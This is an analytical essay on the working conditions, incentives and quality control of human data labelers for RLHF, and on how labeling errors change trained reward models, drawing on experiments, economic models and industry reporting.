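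People work carefully for reasons other than money. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), 1,318 Americans and 1,153 Indians labeled images. Workers who believed the task had a worthwhile purpose labeled more images but did not label them significantly better. Those who believed the researchers would discard their labels did worse work. Remotasks workers labeled for projects with meaningless code names, so they may have had little sense of purpose, but they had no particular reason to think their labels would be discarded.

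### Speed, targets and long shifts

Pay per task rewards speed. If a label pays 10 cents and takes a minute to do carefully, a careful worker earns $6 an hour. A worker who spends 30 seconds on each label earns $12 an hour, and would still earn $7.20 if the client rejected 40 percent of the labels and didn't pay for them. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, but an employer can bring it back by setting an hourly quota.

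Suppose a vendor expects 240 comparisons in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes. If each comparison involves two 300-word answers and a labeler reads 240 words a minute, reading both takes two and a half minutes. She can't meet the target without skipping some of the text, and she has no time to look anything up. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems American data workers face.

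The link between time and typos in Ho and colleagues' experiment fits this concern, but conscientious people may both take longer and find more typos. The experiment gave cleaner evidence by randomly assigning workers one of two bonus targets, which were to find at least five typos or 25 percent of the number that other workers found. With 20 typos in the article, the two targets were nearly the same, yet workers with the target of five found 1.9 fewer. People may treat a low, definite target as all they need to do. Mason and Watts, however, found that paying people only for a completed set of tasks produced better work for less money than paying for each piece, so the effect of a quota seems to depend on whether it counts errors found or tasks completed.

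Tasks in the image experiment lasted about nine minutes on average, so they provide little evidence about the eighth hour of a shift. Fatigue is also hard to measure on a platform because freelancers, unlike office workers on a fixed shift, can log off when they are tired. The people still working late at night may be the ones who tire least, which would make long sessions look less harmful to accuracy than they are. A vendor could get better evidence by placing tasks of equal difficulty at random points in a fixed shift and comparing each worker's accuracy early and late.

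Working conditions could matter either more or less for judging advanced AI models than for finding typos. A reader who reaches a misspelled word will probably recognize it, but a labeler can read a financial analysis three times without noticing a false assumption. For a labeler without the right training, the task is more like transcribing an unfamiliar accent, and neither a bonus nor another ten minutes will help much. An accountant, however, might find the error with ten more minutes. Time pressure should therefore harm label quality most when labelers are able to find the error but need time to check.

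Pay also affects who does the work. The experiments randomly assigned rates to people who were already on Mechanical Turk, or who had already accepted the task, to separate the effect of pay on effort from its effect on recruitment. If an AI company cuts its rate from $80 to $20 an hour, the remaining workers may try just as hard, but the accountants may have left. The finding that pay affects dropout but not performance is therefore less reassuring for work that depends on experience.

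### Contact with the people who set the task

A careful worker can still produce bad labels if she misunderstands what the buyer wants. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of annotators at IBM over about a year. Seven internal annotators could message the researchers directly and meet them on video calls. Forty external annotators worked for an annotation company and could communicate with the researchers only through its representative.

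Both groups wrote conversations to test a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. They had to ask it difficult questions, search for relevant passages and correct its answers. Reviewers accepted 87 percent of the internal group's conversations, compared with 69 percent of the external group's. The actual gap was larger, because the annotation company had already rejected 309 of 800 external conversations. If the ones that IBM reviewed were typical, only about 42 percent of the original external conversations were good enough.

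The internal annotators took an average of 60 to 75 minutes per conversation, and the external ones took 30 to 45. But using the midpoints and including time spent on rejected work, the external annotators took longer to produce each acceptable conversation, about 89 minutes compared with 78 for the internal annotators.

Contact with the researchers may not explain all of this. The internal annotators had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the external ones earned money only for accepted conversations. The internal annotators also reviewed the conversations and may have preferred their own group's work. An automated check had flagged 74 percent of the external conversations they rejected, but also 60 percent of those they accepted.

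The best evidence for the value of contact comes from comparing the groups before and after the researchers gave them feedback. In the pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy, and their work looked fairly similar:

| Average per conversation | Internal, pilot | External, pilot | Internal, after feedback | External, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
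| Corrected answers | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different passages used | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

Part of the later gap arose because the internal conversations had almost twice as many questions. The internal group also corrected more answers per question, but it had already done so in the pilot. The number of different passages used per question changed more clearly. Both groups used about 1.1 in the pilot, but after the feedback the internal group used about 2.25 and the external group about 1.74. Experience and pay alone can't easily explain a gap that wasn't there in the pilot, though they might have helped the internal group make better use of the feedback.

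Practice did not make up for a lack of feedback. In a later survey, three of the ten external annotators who had created more than 100 conversations still described the steps in the wrong order. Workers can still have contact with the buyer when the work is outsourced to another country, and annotators in OpenAI's InstructGPT project could ask researchers questions in a chat room. But each additional subcontractor makes such contact harder, and workers can't send questions to a buyer they can't identify.

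### Passing the task to a chatbot

Workers can also save time by asking a chatbot to do the task. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that Mechanical Turk workers used language models to produce 33 to 46 percent of their summaries of medical research. The share may be lower for tasks that are harder to paste into a chatbot, and the estimate relied on imperfect software for detecting machine-written text.

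In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT logs of 408 people with 712,930 submissions they had made on Prolific, a research platform, between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68 percent of these people had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but it had helped with only 1 percent of all submissions. That rate did not rise detectably over three years.

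Just 21 people accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions, or more than 200 each. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to a small labeling project, which might have none of these heavy users or several. The 1 percent figure could also be too high, because all 408 people used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low, because most of them also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. The participants lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, so the rate could be quite different in Kenya or the Philippines.

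Using ChatGPT rarely cost workers their pay. Prolific's clients paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions clearly banned AI and the client had made a decision. Better pay may not solve the problem. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common on submissions with higher rewards, even after allowing for how long they took. Better-paid studies may have been harder, so this doesn't show that paying more encourages cheating, but it also doesn't support the idea that people use chatbots mainly because the pay is low.

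Suspected chatbot use differs greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in mid-2025 and recorded copying and pasting. They suspected 8 percent of the workers on Prolific of using a chatbot, compared with 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure was only four of 50 people, and across three versions of the survey it was five of 150. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or using several accounts.

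Taking away a shortcut doesn't make people want to do the work properly. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they suspected at least 27.5 percent of workers of using chatbots, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who collect written answers reported seeing responses written by chatbots. Preference labels are harder to check than written answers, because a choice of A over B contains no text to inspect for signs of a chatbot. About half of the assisted submissions on Prolific involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which the platform's AI detector does not examine.

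Paid AI trainers use chatbots too. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed contractors who rate and criticize ChatGPT's responses. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. Another contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox of either choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These interviews are closer to real RLHF work than the Prolific data, but they can't show how common either behavior is.

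### Random errors and shared errors

Someone who picks answers at random adds errors that other workers can outvote. Suppose five people label the same pair independently, each with a flip rate of 20 percent, meaning they choose the wrong answer one time in five. The majority will be wrong only about 6 percent of the time.

Majority voting doesn't correct a bias that the labelers share, and adding labelers can make the result more consistent but less accurate. If one answer is long and confidently worded but contains an error, and the other is short and correct, labelers with no time to check may go by appearances. If each has a 60 percent chance of choosing the long answer, a majority of five labelers will choose it about 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85 percent of the time.

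Time pressure could plausibly produce this kind of bias, because labelers can judge length and tone at a glance, but checking accuracy takes longer. Human preference data has at least one shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites research showing that people tend to prefer responses that agree with a user's stated views. Well-paid labelers with plenty of time could have this bias too, so its presence isn't evidence that bad conditions cause it.

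Chatbots can also give many workers the same bias. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist as their ideal dinner guest, six of them Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 people. If several labelers ask the same chatbot which response is better, they may seem to agree independently when they are all repeating the chatbot's opinion.

The suspected users were also less likely to answer a multiple-choice reading question correctly (67.4 percent, compared with 90.9 percent of the others). Leading chatbots could answer it easily, so these workers may have used a chatbot only for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. One hurried person can therefore add both shared and random errors to the same dataset.

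### Distress and the rater state audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in a July 2026 paper and its September revision, propose that distress could cause another shared bias. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval over ones that also ask questions or suggest practical help. A model trained on their labels might then offer people in distress comfort and approval without questions or practical suggestions.

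Distress could affect preference labels in two ways. A worker might label violent material in the morning and rank chatbot answers in the afternoon, while still upset. Or the ranking task itself might include conversations about abuse or suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that distress changed the preference labels behind any model. Most of the evidence that data work causes distress comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and it is unclear how many of those workers also rank answers.

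They argue that the bias would survive in a large dataset. If strained raters produce a share *f* of the labels, and strain raises their chance of choosing the more comforting answer by *δ*, that answer's overall share rises by *f* × *δ*. If *f* is 20 percent and *δ* is 15 percentage points, the increase is 3 points, and collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would not change it.

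Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. For raters in groups of *n* whose judgments have a correlation of *ρ* within each group, the equivalent number of independent raters is the total divided by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*. In an illustrative example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, because the divisor is 20.9. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

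Outsiders can't usually see the labels, so the proposed audit examines models' responses instead. It uses 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories:

| Prompts | Expected response if the bias is present |
|---|---|
| Grief, abuse and other trauma | Immediate comfort, few qualifications and little redirection to practical help |
| Loneliness and lost relationships | The same |
| Neutral questions and tasks | Nothing unusual |
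| Borderline safety cases, such as suicidal thoughts | Fewer refusals, and warmer wording in those that remain |

The auditor collects at least five responses per prompt from each model, then repeats the test without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Software counts hedges, references to therapy and phrases that express unconditional approval. It also records how early comfort appears and how much there is compared with practical suggestions. For the trauma and loneliness prompts, the auditor compares the results with replies people wrote on peer support forums. Unusual warmth that appears only in response to distress would fit the hypothesis, but a model that is equally warm about grief and tax forms probably just has a friendly style.

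The pattern fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. A company might have deliberately trained its model to comfort people, or the pattern might come from other training data. The peer support forums are also an imperfect comparison, because their members may offer a lot of approval and little advice.

The planned pilot would compare a total of 3,000 responses from three stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model. A change between stages couldn't be a direct effect of distressed human raters, because another AI model, GPT-4o, rated the new preference pairs used to train Tulu 3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot as a test of whether their measurements work, and have not reported results from it.

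AI companies and vendors could test the hypothesis more directly if they keep records of who labeled what and when. They could check whether a worker's choices shift after a run of disturbing prompts and shift back after a break, while allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions. Stable choices would count against the hypothesis. A controlled experiment would provide stronger evidence, but deliberately distressing people raises ethical problems. If workers already do both safety labeling and answer ranking, a vendor could instead randomize which they do first, without adding to the disturbing material they see.

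## Whether buyers can detect good work and pay for it

Workers sometimes produce better labels when they have more time, a bonus for accuracy or direct contact with the buyer. A buyer has a commercial reason to pay for these only if it can tell good labels from bad ones. If buyers can tell the difference, a vendor that treats its workers well can charge more, and a country gains less from offering cheap labor. But a preference label looks the same whether the worker spent ten minutes on it or ten seconds.

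Suppose a careful label costs a vendor 10 cents to produce and is worth 12 cents to the buyer, while a careless one costs 5 cents and is worth 6. A buyer who can't tell them apart, and expects half the labels to be careless, will pay at most 9 cents. The careful vendor loses at least a cent on every label, so it has to label carelessly or close. Once only careless labels remain, buyers will pay at most 6 cents. The buyer and the careful vendor would both have gained from a price of 11 cents, but the vendor couldn't prove its labels were careful.

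The same problem, which economists call hidden effort or moral hazard, arises between a buyer and an individual worker. The buyer wants care but sees only the labels, so a worker who skips the reading may earn as much as a careful one.

### A bonus for passing ten gold questions

One remedy is to mix gold questions into the ordinary tasks and pay a bonus to anyone who gets enough of them right. Suppose a careful worker is right 90 percent of the time and a careless one 60 percent. With 10 gold questions and a pass mark of 8, a worker's chance of passing is the sum of her chances of getting exactly 8, 9 and 10 right. If her accuracy is *a*, that is:

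45*a*⁸(1 − *a*)² + 10*a*⁹(1 − *a*) + *a*¹⁰

The careful worker passes about 93 percent of the time and the careless one about 17 percent, so care raises the chance of a bonus by about 76 percentage points. If the worker values the extra time and effort at *c*, care is worthwhile only when the bonus is at least *c*/0.7625, or about 1.31*c*.

For example, if working carefully takes an extra half hour, which the worker values at $2, the bonus must be at least $2.62. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 16, the careful worker passes 96 percent of the time and the careless one 5 percent. The minimum bonus then falls to $2.21, but the buyer must pay for ten more answers that it already knows.

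### When honest raters disagree

These figures depend on every gold question having a right answer, and many comparisons between chatbot responses don't have one. Suppose 70 percent of careful people prefer one response and 30 percent the other, and the expert who writes the answer key is as likely as anyone else to side with the minority. A careful worker then matches the key 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a worker who flips a coin matches it 50 percent of the time. With 10 questions and a pass mark of 8, the careful worker passes and earns the bonus 14 percent of the time, and the coin-flipper 5 percent. The bonus has to be 12 times the cost of care to make care worthwhile.

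Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, examined how serious this problem is in real preference data. In their model, a worker answers some share of comparisons carefully, giving her honest preference, and answers the rest at random. The company can't see that share, so it asks an expert to inspect some of her labels. On three datasets with many close comparisons, the expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per worker to identify careless workers reliably. The expert would need to inspect far fewer on a fourth dataset, in which most preferences were clear.

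Those numbers are a best case because they assume the test can use the true share of people who prefer each response. If a worker produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to inspect a few hundred of them every week. A company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labeling instead, but it would then need a way to check their work.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing workers some comparisons twice to see whether they give the same answer. The chance that the two answers match is 1/2 + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2, where *δ* (delta) allows for careful people changing their minds. If *δ* is 0.1, a fully careful worker repeats her answer 95 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of comparisons repeats hers 86 percent of the time. In the 70–30 example, these two workers would match an expert 58 and 56 percent of the time, a difference that is much harder to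 detect.

However, repeating questions catches only random carelessness. A worker who always picks the longer response will give the same answer both times, and so may one who asks the same chatbot each time. If time pressure leads people to take shortcuts like these, the repeated questions won't reveal them.

### Pass marks and pay for each correct answer

The same paper compares two ways to turn test results into pay. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to workers who reach a pass mark, while a linear contract pays them a little more for each check they pass. The worker's payoff is *G*(*w*) − *E*(*η*), where *G*(*w*) is the value she places on her pay, *w*, and *E*(*η*) is the effort of being careful. The company's payoff is *μ*(*η*) − *w*, the value of her labels minus her pay.

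Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how much the company loses because it can't observe *η* directly. As the number of checks *n* grows, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the best binary contract and 1/*n* under the best linear one. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut the loss to about 44 percent of its former size under the binary contract and about 25 percent under the linear one.

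Binary contracts do worse because workers can aim just above the pass mark. With 100 clear gold questions and a pass mark of 80, a worker who is right 90 percent of the time is almost certain to pass. She could let her accuracy drop to 85 percent and still pass about 93 percent of the time. Under a linear contract, every additional mistake would reduce her expected pay. Binary contracts did better in earlier theory, but that theory assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort, as in the example of workers who are right either 90 or 60 percent of the time.

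### Choosing good gold questions

Some of the same researchers tested gold questions on real workers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a good gold question has an answer known with certainty and looks like an ordinary task. A question with an uncertain answer can't separate thoughtful workers from careless ones, and workers who can spot a gold question can be careful on it and rush through the rest.

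To find such questions cheaply, they used an existing reward model to pick out the comparisons it was most certain about. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90 percent of the comparisons in the most certain tenth. Human experts could then remove any bad questions. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions, because workers can more easily learn to recognize a small set.

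In the experiment, 90 people recruited on Prolific chose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Workers who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. The gold questions looked like all the others for 45 of the workers, while the other 45 saw them with an added instruction to select a particular response.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven if the worker passed | If the worker failed |
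|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told the worker which response to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the workers somewhat better, by 11 percentage points compared with 7. With so few workers and only seven other questions each, the difference between the two types of question could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that gold questions can help identify better workers, but it had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

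Workers who failed the ordinary-looking gold questions still answered about 5.7 of the other seven questions correctly on average, compared with 6.5 for those who passed. A buyer who rejected all the work from those who failed would throw away many good labels.

Another drawback of choosing gold questions with a reward model is that a worker can pass by agreeing with the model where it is most confident, which reveals little about whether she would notice its mistakes. The buyer most needs human judgment on subtle comparisons, which make the worst gold questions.

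### Spam on a project for experts

Large vendors can have trouble catching even obvious cheating. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a report by the magazine *Inc.* on a Scale AI program for Google called "Bulba Experts." Contractors on the program submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024, according to internal documents obtained by *Inc.* Google wanted people with particular degrees for some projects, but a former manager said nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the team. Former contractors said many spammers got paid.

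Scale called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before delivering anything to customers. If so, the data Google received may have been much cleaner than what contractors submitted. But paying the spammers would still undermine the incentive to work carefully.

Scale's memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Remotasks left Kenya and Pakistan near the end of this period. The documents make it more plausible that fraud was the reason, but they don't prove it.

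Excluding a country is a crude way to control quality because it can deter honest workers more than spammers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants from one country are spammers. After a ban, half of the spammers get back in by disguising their location, but only a tenth of the honest applicants are willing to. The platform then has 150 spammers and 70 honest workers from that country, so the share of spammers has risen from 30 to 68 percent. The trade in borrowed accounts that AlgorithmWatch investigated adds to the problem, because a platform that can't tell who is doing a task will have trouble judging that person's record.

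### Vendors that sell expertise

Buyers can pay for people whose qualifications suggest they will do good work, instead of testing everyone. In October 2026, recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Mercor, which recruits such experts, has grown quickly. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody puts its network at more than five million experts. If about 30,000 work in a typical week, as Mercor has reported, that is fewer than one in 150.

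Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 percent more than a year earlier, and about 91 percent of it came from AI model developers. These figures come from a financial document that The Information reported on and 茄子 (2026) summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"). About two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. But Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33 percent to 56 percent by 2030, which would leave at most 44 percent for contractors and other direct costs. Hourly pay would not necessarily fall, because a change in what the company sells could explain part of the rise in margin. Still, buyers could spend more on quality without workers getting a larger share.

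Buyers seem to notice differences between vendors. In June 2025, OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale AI and had been looking for more specialized data elsewhere, according to Fortune (2025). The news came days after OpenAI's competitor Meta bought a stake in Scale, so quality may not have been the only reason. Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* offers better evidence, because Meta had a financial reason to favor Scale. Several sources said that Meta's researchers nonetheless considered Scale's data low quality and preferred two other vendors, Mercor and Surge. A developer that can't judge one worker's label may still be able to compare large batches from two vendors.

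On December 3, 2026, Business Insider reported that Scale had laid off dozens of employees from its frontier data team, which helps AI companies refine and evaluate their models. Scale confirmed that it had cut jobs and said it was restructuring the team to meet customers' changing needs (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). It had already cut 200 staff and 500 contractors in July 2025 after expanding too quickly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*. In July 2026, Scale hired a former Google Cloud executive as CEO. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) describes the hire as a sign that the company is turning toward business customers.

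The December layoffs are weak evidence that buyers punish low quality. Scale may have lost work because its data was poor, but Meta's competitors also had reason to avoid a vendor that Meta partly owned, and the largest AI companies are doing more data work themselves.

Qualifications can also mislead buyers. Casilli argues in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* that Scale recruited highly educated people to impress investors, then left thousands of them idle while others did the labeling for minimal pay. The post is polemical and relies on other people's investigations. If it is right, a client who saw a list of PhDs would have learned little about who produced the labels.

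### Whether better pay spreads

Demand for experts could raise pay more widely if the vendors of routine labels had to compete for the same workers. A graduate in Nairobi who could earn $50 an hour on another platform would be much harder to keep at $2. But many of the better jobs may not be open to her. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Only 18 percent accepted applicants from anywhere, though Kenyans may be eligible for some of the others, so the share open to them could be higher.

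The same site compares pay between platforms in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*:

| Type of work | Highest median hourly rate | Lowest median hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance, all countries | $300 (Surge AI) | $12 (Welo Data) |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $300 (Surge AI) | $24 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT, all countries | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
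| English-language work, all countries | $160 (Alignerr) | $12 (OpenTrain AI) |

Part of the 25-fold pay gap in the first row arises because Surge AI and Welo Data hire in different countries. But the gap is still more than 12-fold among jobs open to Americans, so the market is also divided within the United States. These are advertised rates for broad categories, and one platform may be hiring surgeons while another is hiring medical students. The rates also exclude most of the people who label data in vendors' offices.

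Some of the best-paid work requires local knowledge, such as American law, but a physics problem doesn't, so there is less reason to exclude a qualified Kenyan. The minimum bonus in the gold-question example depends on how much a worker values her time, so careful work should cost a buyer less in Nairobi than in New York. Buyers who could test skill cheaply would have good reason to hire in both places. One likely reason buyers don't hire in both is that an American company can verify an American license more easily than a Kenyan degree.

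The two kinds of work can also grow side by side. For $1 million, a developer can buy 2,500 hours from lawyers at $400 an hour or 500,000 hours from annotators at $2. It might hire the lawyers to write grading criteria and leave the large volume of routine judgments to annotators or software. The evidence so far suggests a divided market more than rising standards for everyone, although advertised rates can't show whether individual workers move between the two parts.

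Even well-paid work can be insecure. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) draws on interviews with four people who had worked for Uber's AI training business, and describes high pay along with chaotic schedules and unexplained dismissals. The content writer whom 凤凰网 follows had to let Mercor install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor once sent her an offer on a Sunday evening, with a training session 45 minutes after she signed. She had just lost another project without warning, so she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

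### When quality checks make conditions worse

Strict checks can hurt the careful workers they are supposed to reward. In the first gold-question example, a careful worker fails 7 percent of the time through bad luck. If she takes the test every week and loses only a bonus when she fails, this is a nuisance. If the platform also withholds that week's ordinary pay, she works between three and four weeks a year without pay, on average. If it closes the account of anyone who fails, only about 2 percent of careful workers will keep their accounts for a year.

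Both 2025 papers assume that workers dislike risk and can turn down a contract, so the company has to compensate them for the chance of losing pay unfairly. A platform worker with few alternatives may have to accept the risk without compensation. Her income then becomes less predictable, and a buyer who looks only at accuracy won't notice.

Workers are sometimes penalized by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale kept spreadsheets labeling contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and other files recording pay disputes and people who had been "mistakenly banned". The company left these files in publicly accessible documents, along with workers' email addresses. The files don't show how common such mistakes were, but they suggest Scale knew about some of them.

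Weak checks also hurt honest workers. Spammers take tasks that others could have done and may lead a platform to shut out an entire country. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote someone who had earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and was annoyed by people who cheated and then complained about not being paid.

Platforms could protect careful workers without dropping checks. If a platform closed an account only after two failures in a row, a careful worker would have about a 0.5 percent chance of losing her account in any two tests, compared with 69 percent for a careless one. The platform could also pay for the tasks in between and have a person review disputed cases. But a platform with plenty of applicants has little financial reason to do any of this, because replacing a careful worker it bans by mistake costs almost nothing.

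## How labeling errors change the trained model

Rushed or poorly informed workers sometimes pick the wrong response, and buyers' tests catch only some of their mistakes. The rest can harm the trained model a little or a lot, depending largely on whether they cancel out.

### What a wrong label does to the reward

Reward models are based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). So if a share *p* of careful labelers would prefer A, the gap between the two rewards is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If 90 percent would prefer A, the gap is 2.20.

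Suppose the flip rate is *e*, so that a share *e* of the labels record the opposite of what a careful labeler would have chosen. The share of labels favoring A is then:

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

With a flip rate of 20 percent, a true preference of 90 percent shows up as 74 percent, and the estimated reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The preferred response still gets the higher score. More labels help, but the developer needs about six times as many to measure the preference as precisely as without flips. A developer who knows the flip rate can also recover the true preference, since (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 is 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for direct preference optimization and puts most real flip rates between 5 and 20 percent. The correction fails at a flip rate of 50 percent because the labels then contain no information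 about the preference.

Two kinds of ordinary carelessness weaken the recorded preference for the better response without reversing it. A worker who judges 60 percent of comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random has a flip rate of 20 percent, because half of her random answers match the careful choice. Liu and colleagues also describe a worker whose carelessness shrinks every reward gap in the same proportion. If it halves the gaps, a response that would have been preferred 90 percent of the time is preferred 75 percent of the time, and a 60 percent preference falls to 55 percent.

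Shared mistakes are more dangerous because other labelers can't outvote them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. If hurried labelers flip 60 percent of their labels on pairs that need careful checking, a response with a true preference rate of 90 percent is preferred in only 42 percent of the labels. The reward model then learns to score the wrong response higher, and collecting more of these labels doesn't help.

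Correcting for the average flip rate would make this worse. If these pairs are a small part of a dataset in which 20 percent of labels are flipped overall, the correction turns 42 percent into 37 percent. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating a separate flip rate for each pair from features of the responses. This works only if the estimates are accurate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes learning from errors that vary with the prompt as an open problem.

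Reinforcement learning can magnify a small bias in raters' choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which raters would otherwise split evenly between two responses, but a shared bias raises one response's share to 53 percent. This creates a reward gap of only 0.12. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favored response by exp(0.12/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If *λ* is 0.1 and the two responses were equally likely before training, the favored one becomes more than three times as likely as the other. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, and nobody has measured the effect for distressed or hurried raters.

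### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

The formula describes one pair at a time, but a reward model learns from many thousands of pairs and may recover from some errors. Researchers test this by flipping labels on purpose.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind on models that are tiny by current standards. They took labels from a larger reward model, treated them as correct, and flipped between 5 and 50 percent of them. They then trained one model to summarize Reddit posts and another to hold conversations on these labels, and measured how often each beat its untrained starting point.

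When fewer than 30 percent of labels were flipped, flipping another 10 percentage points lowered the model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45 percent. Flipping labels at that rate reduces a 90 percent preference for a response to 54 percent, which still favors the same response. At 50 percent, training made the model worse.

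Gao and colleagues also concentrated the errors on close comparisons and found about the same harm as from random flips. In the cases they tested, only the number of errors seemed to matter. The better response was still preferred on average in all of these cases, so they never tested what happens when most labelers make the same mistake.

A newer experiment came closer to doing so. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used 160,800 human preference labels that Anthropic had published, and swapped up to half of them before training two reward models. For the smaller one, Wu also reversed only the clearest 30 percent of pairs or only the closest 30 percent, and counted how often the reward model's choice on new pairs differed from that of a model trained on the original labels:

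| Labels that Wu reversed | New pairs on which the choice changed |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| The clearest 30% | 23% |
| The closest 30% | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

In Wu's experiment, reversing the labels on the closest pairs did nearly as much damage as making all the labels random. Wu argues that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs, which are also the ones people are most likely to mislabel. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is much harsher than a flip rate of 60 percent.

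A developer who looks only at test accuracy could easily miss this kind of damage. With 10 percent of labels swapped, accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although 11 percent of the reward model's choices changed. The drop was small because about 6 percent of the choices went from right to wrong while 5 percent went from wrong to right. The reward model also relied more on response length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent swapped.

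Wu then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to the same prompt, and scored the choices with the reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels swapped chose no better than random, but its own scores for its choices kept rising as it got more responses to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

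*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found reward models more resilient to labeling errors. It replaced some of the training labels with arbitrary ones and tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Accuracy fell from 84.3 percent to 80.4 percent when a quarter of the labels were replaced, and to 75.7 percent when half were. An arbitrary label is right about half the time, so these replacements flipped roughly 12 and 25 percent of the labels.

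*Beyond Binary Preferences* found that consistent shifts in how raters used the scale hardly mattered, while *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found that consistent biases did more damage than random errors. These results are compatible because the second experiment trained a system to predict people's ratings. A rater who gives every response two extra points distorts that system's predictions but still ranks the better response first.

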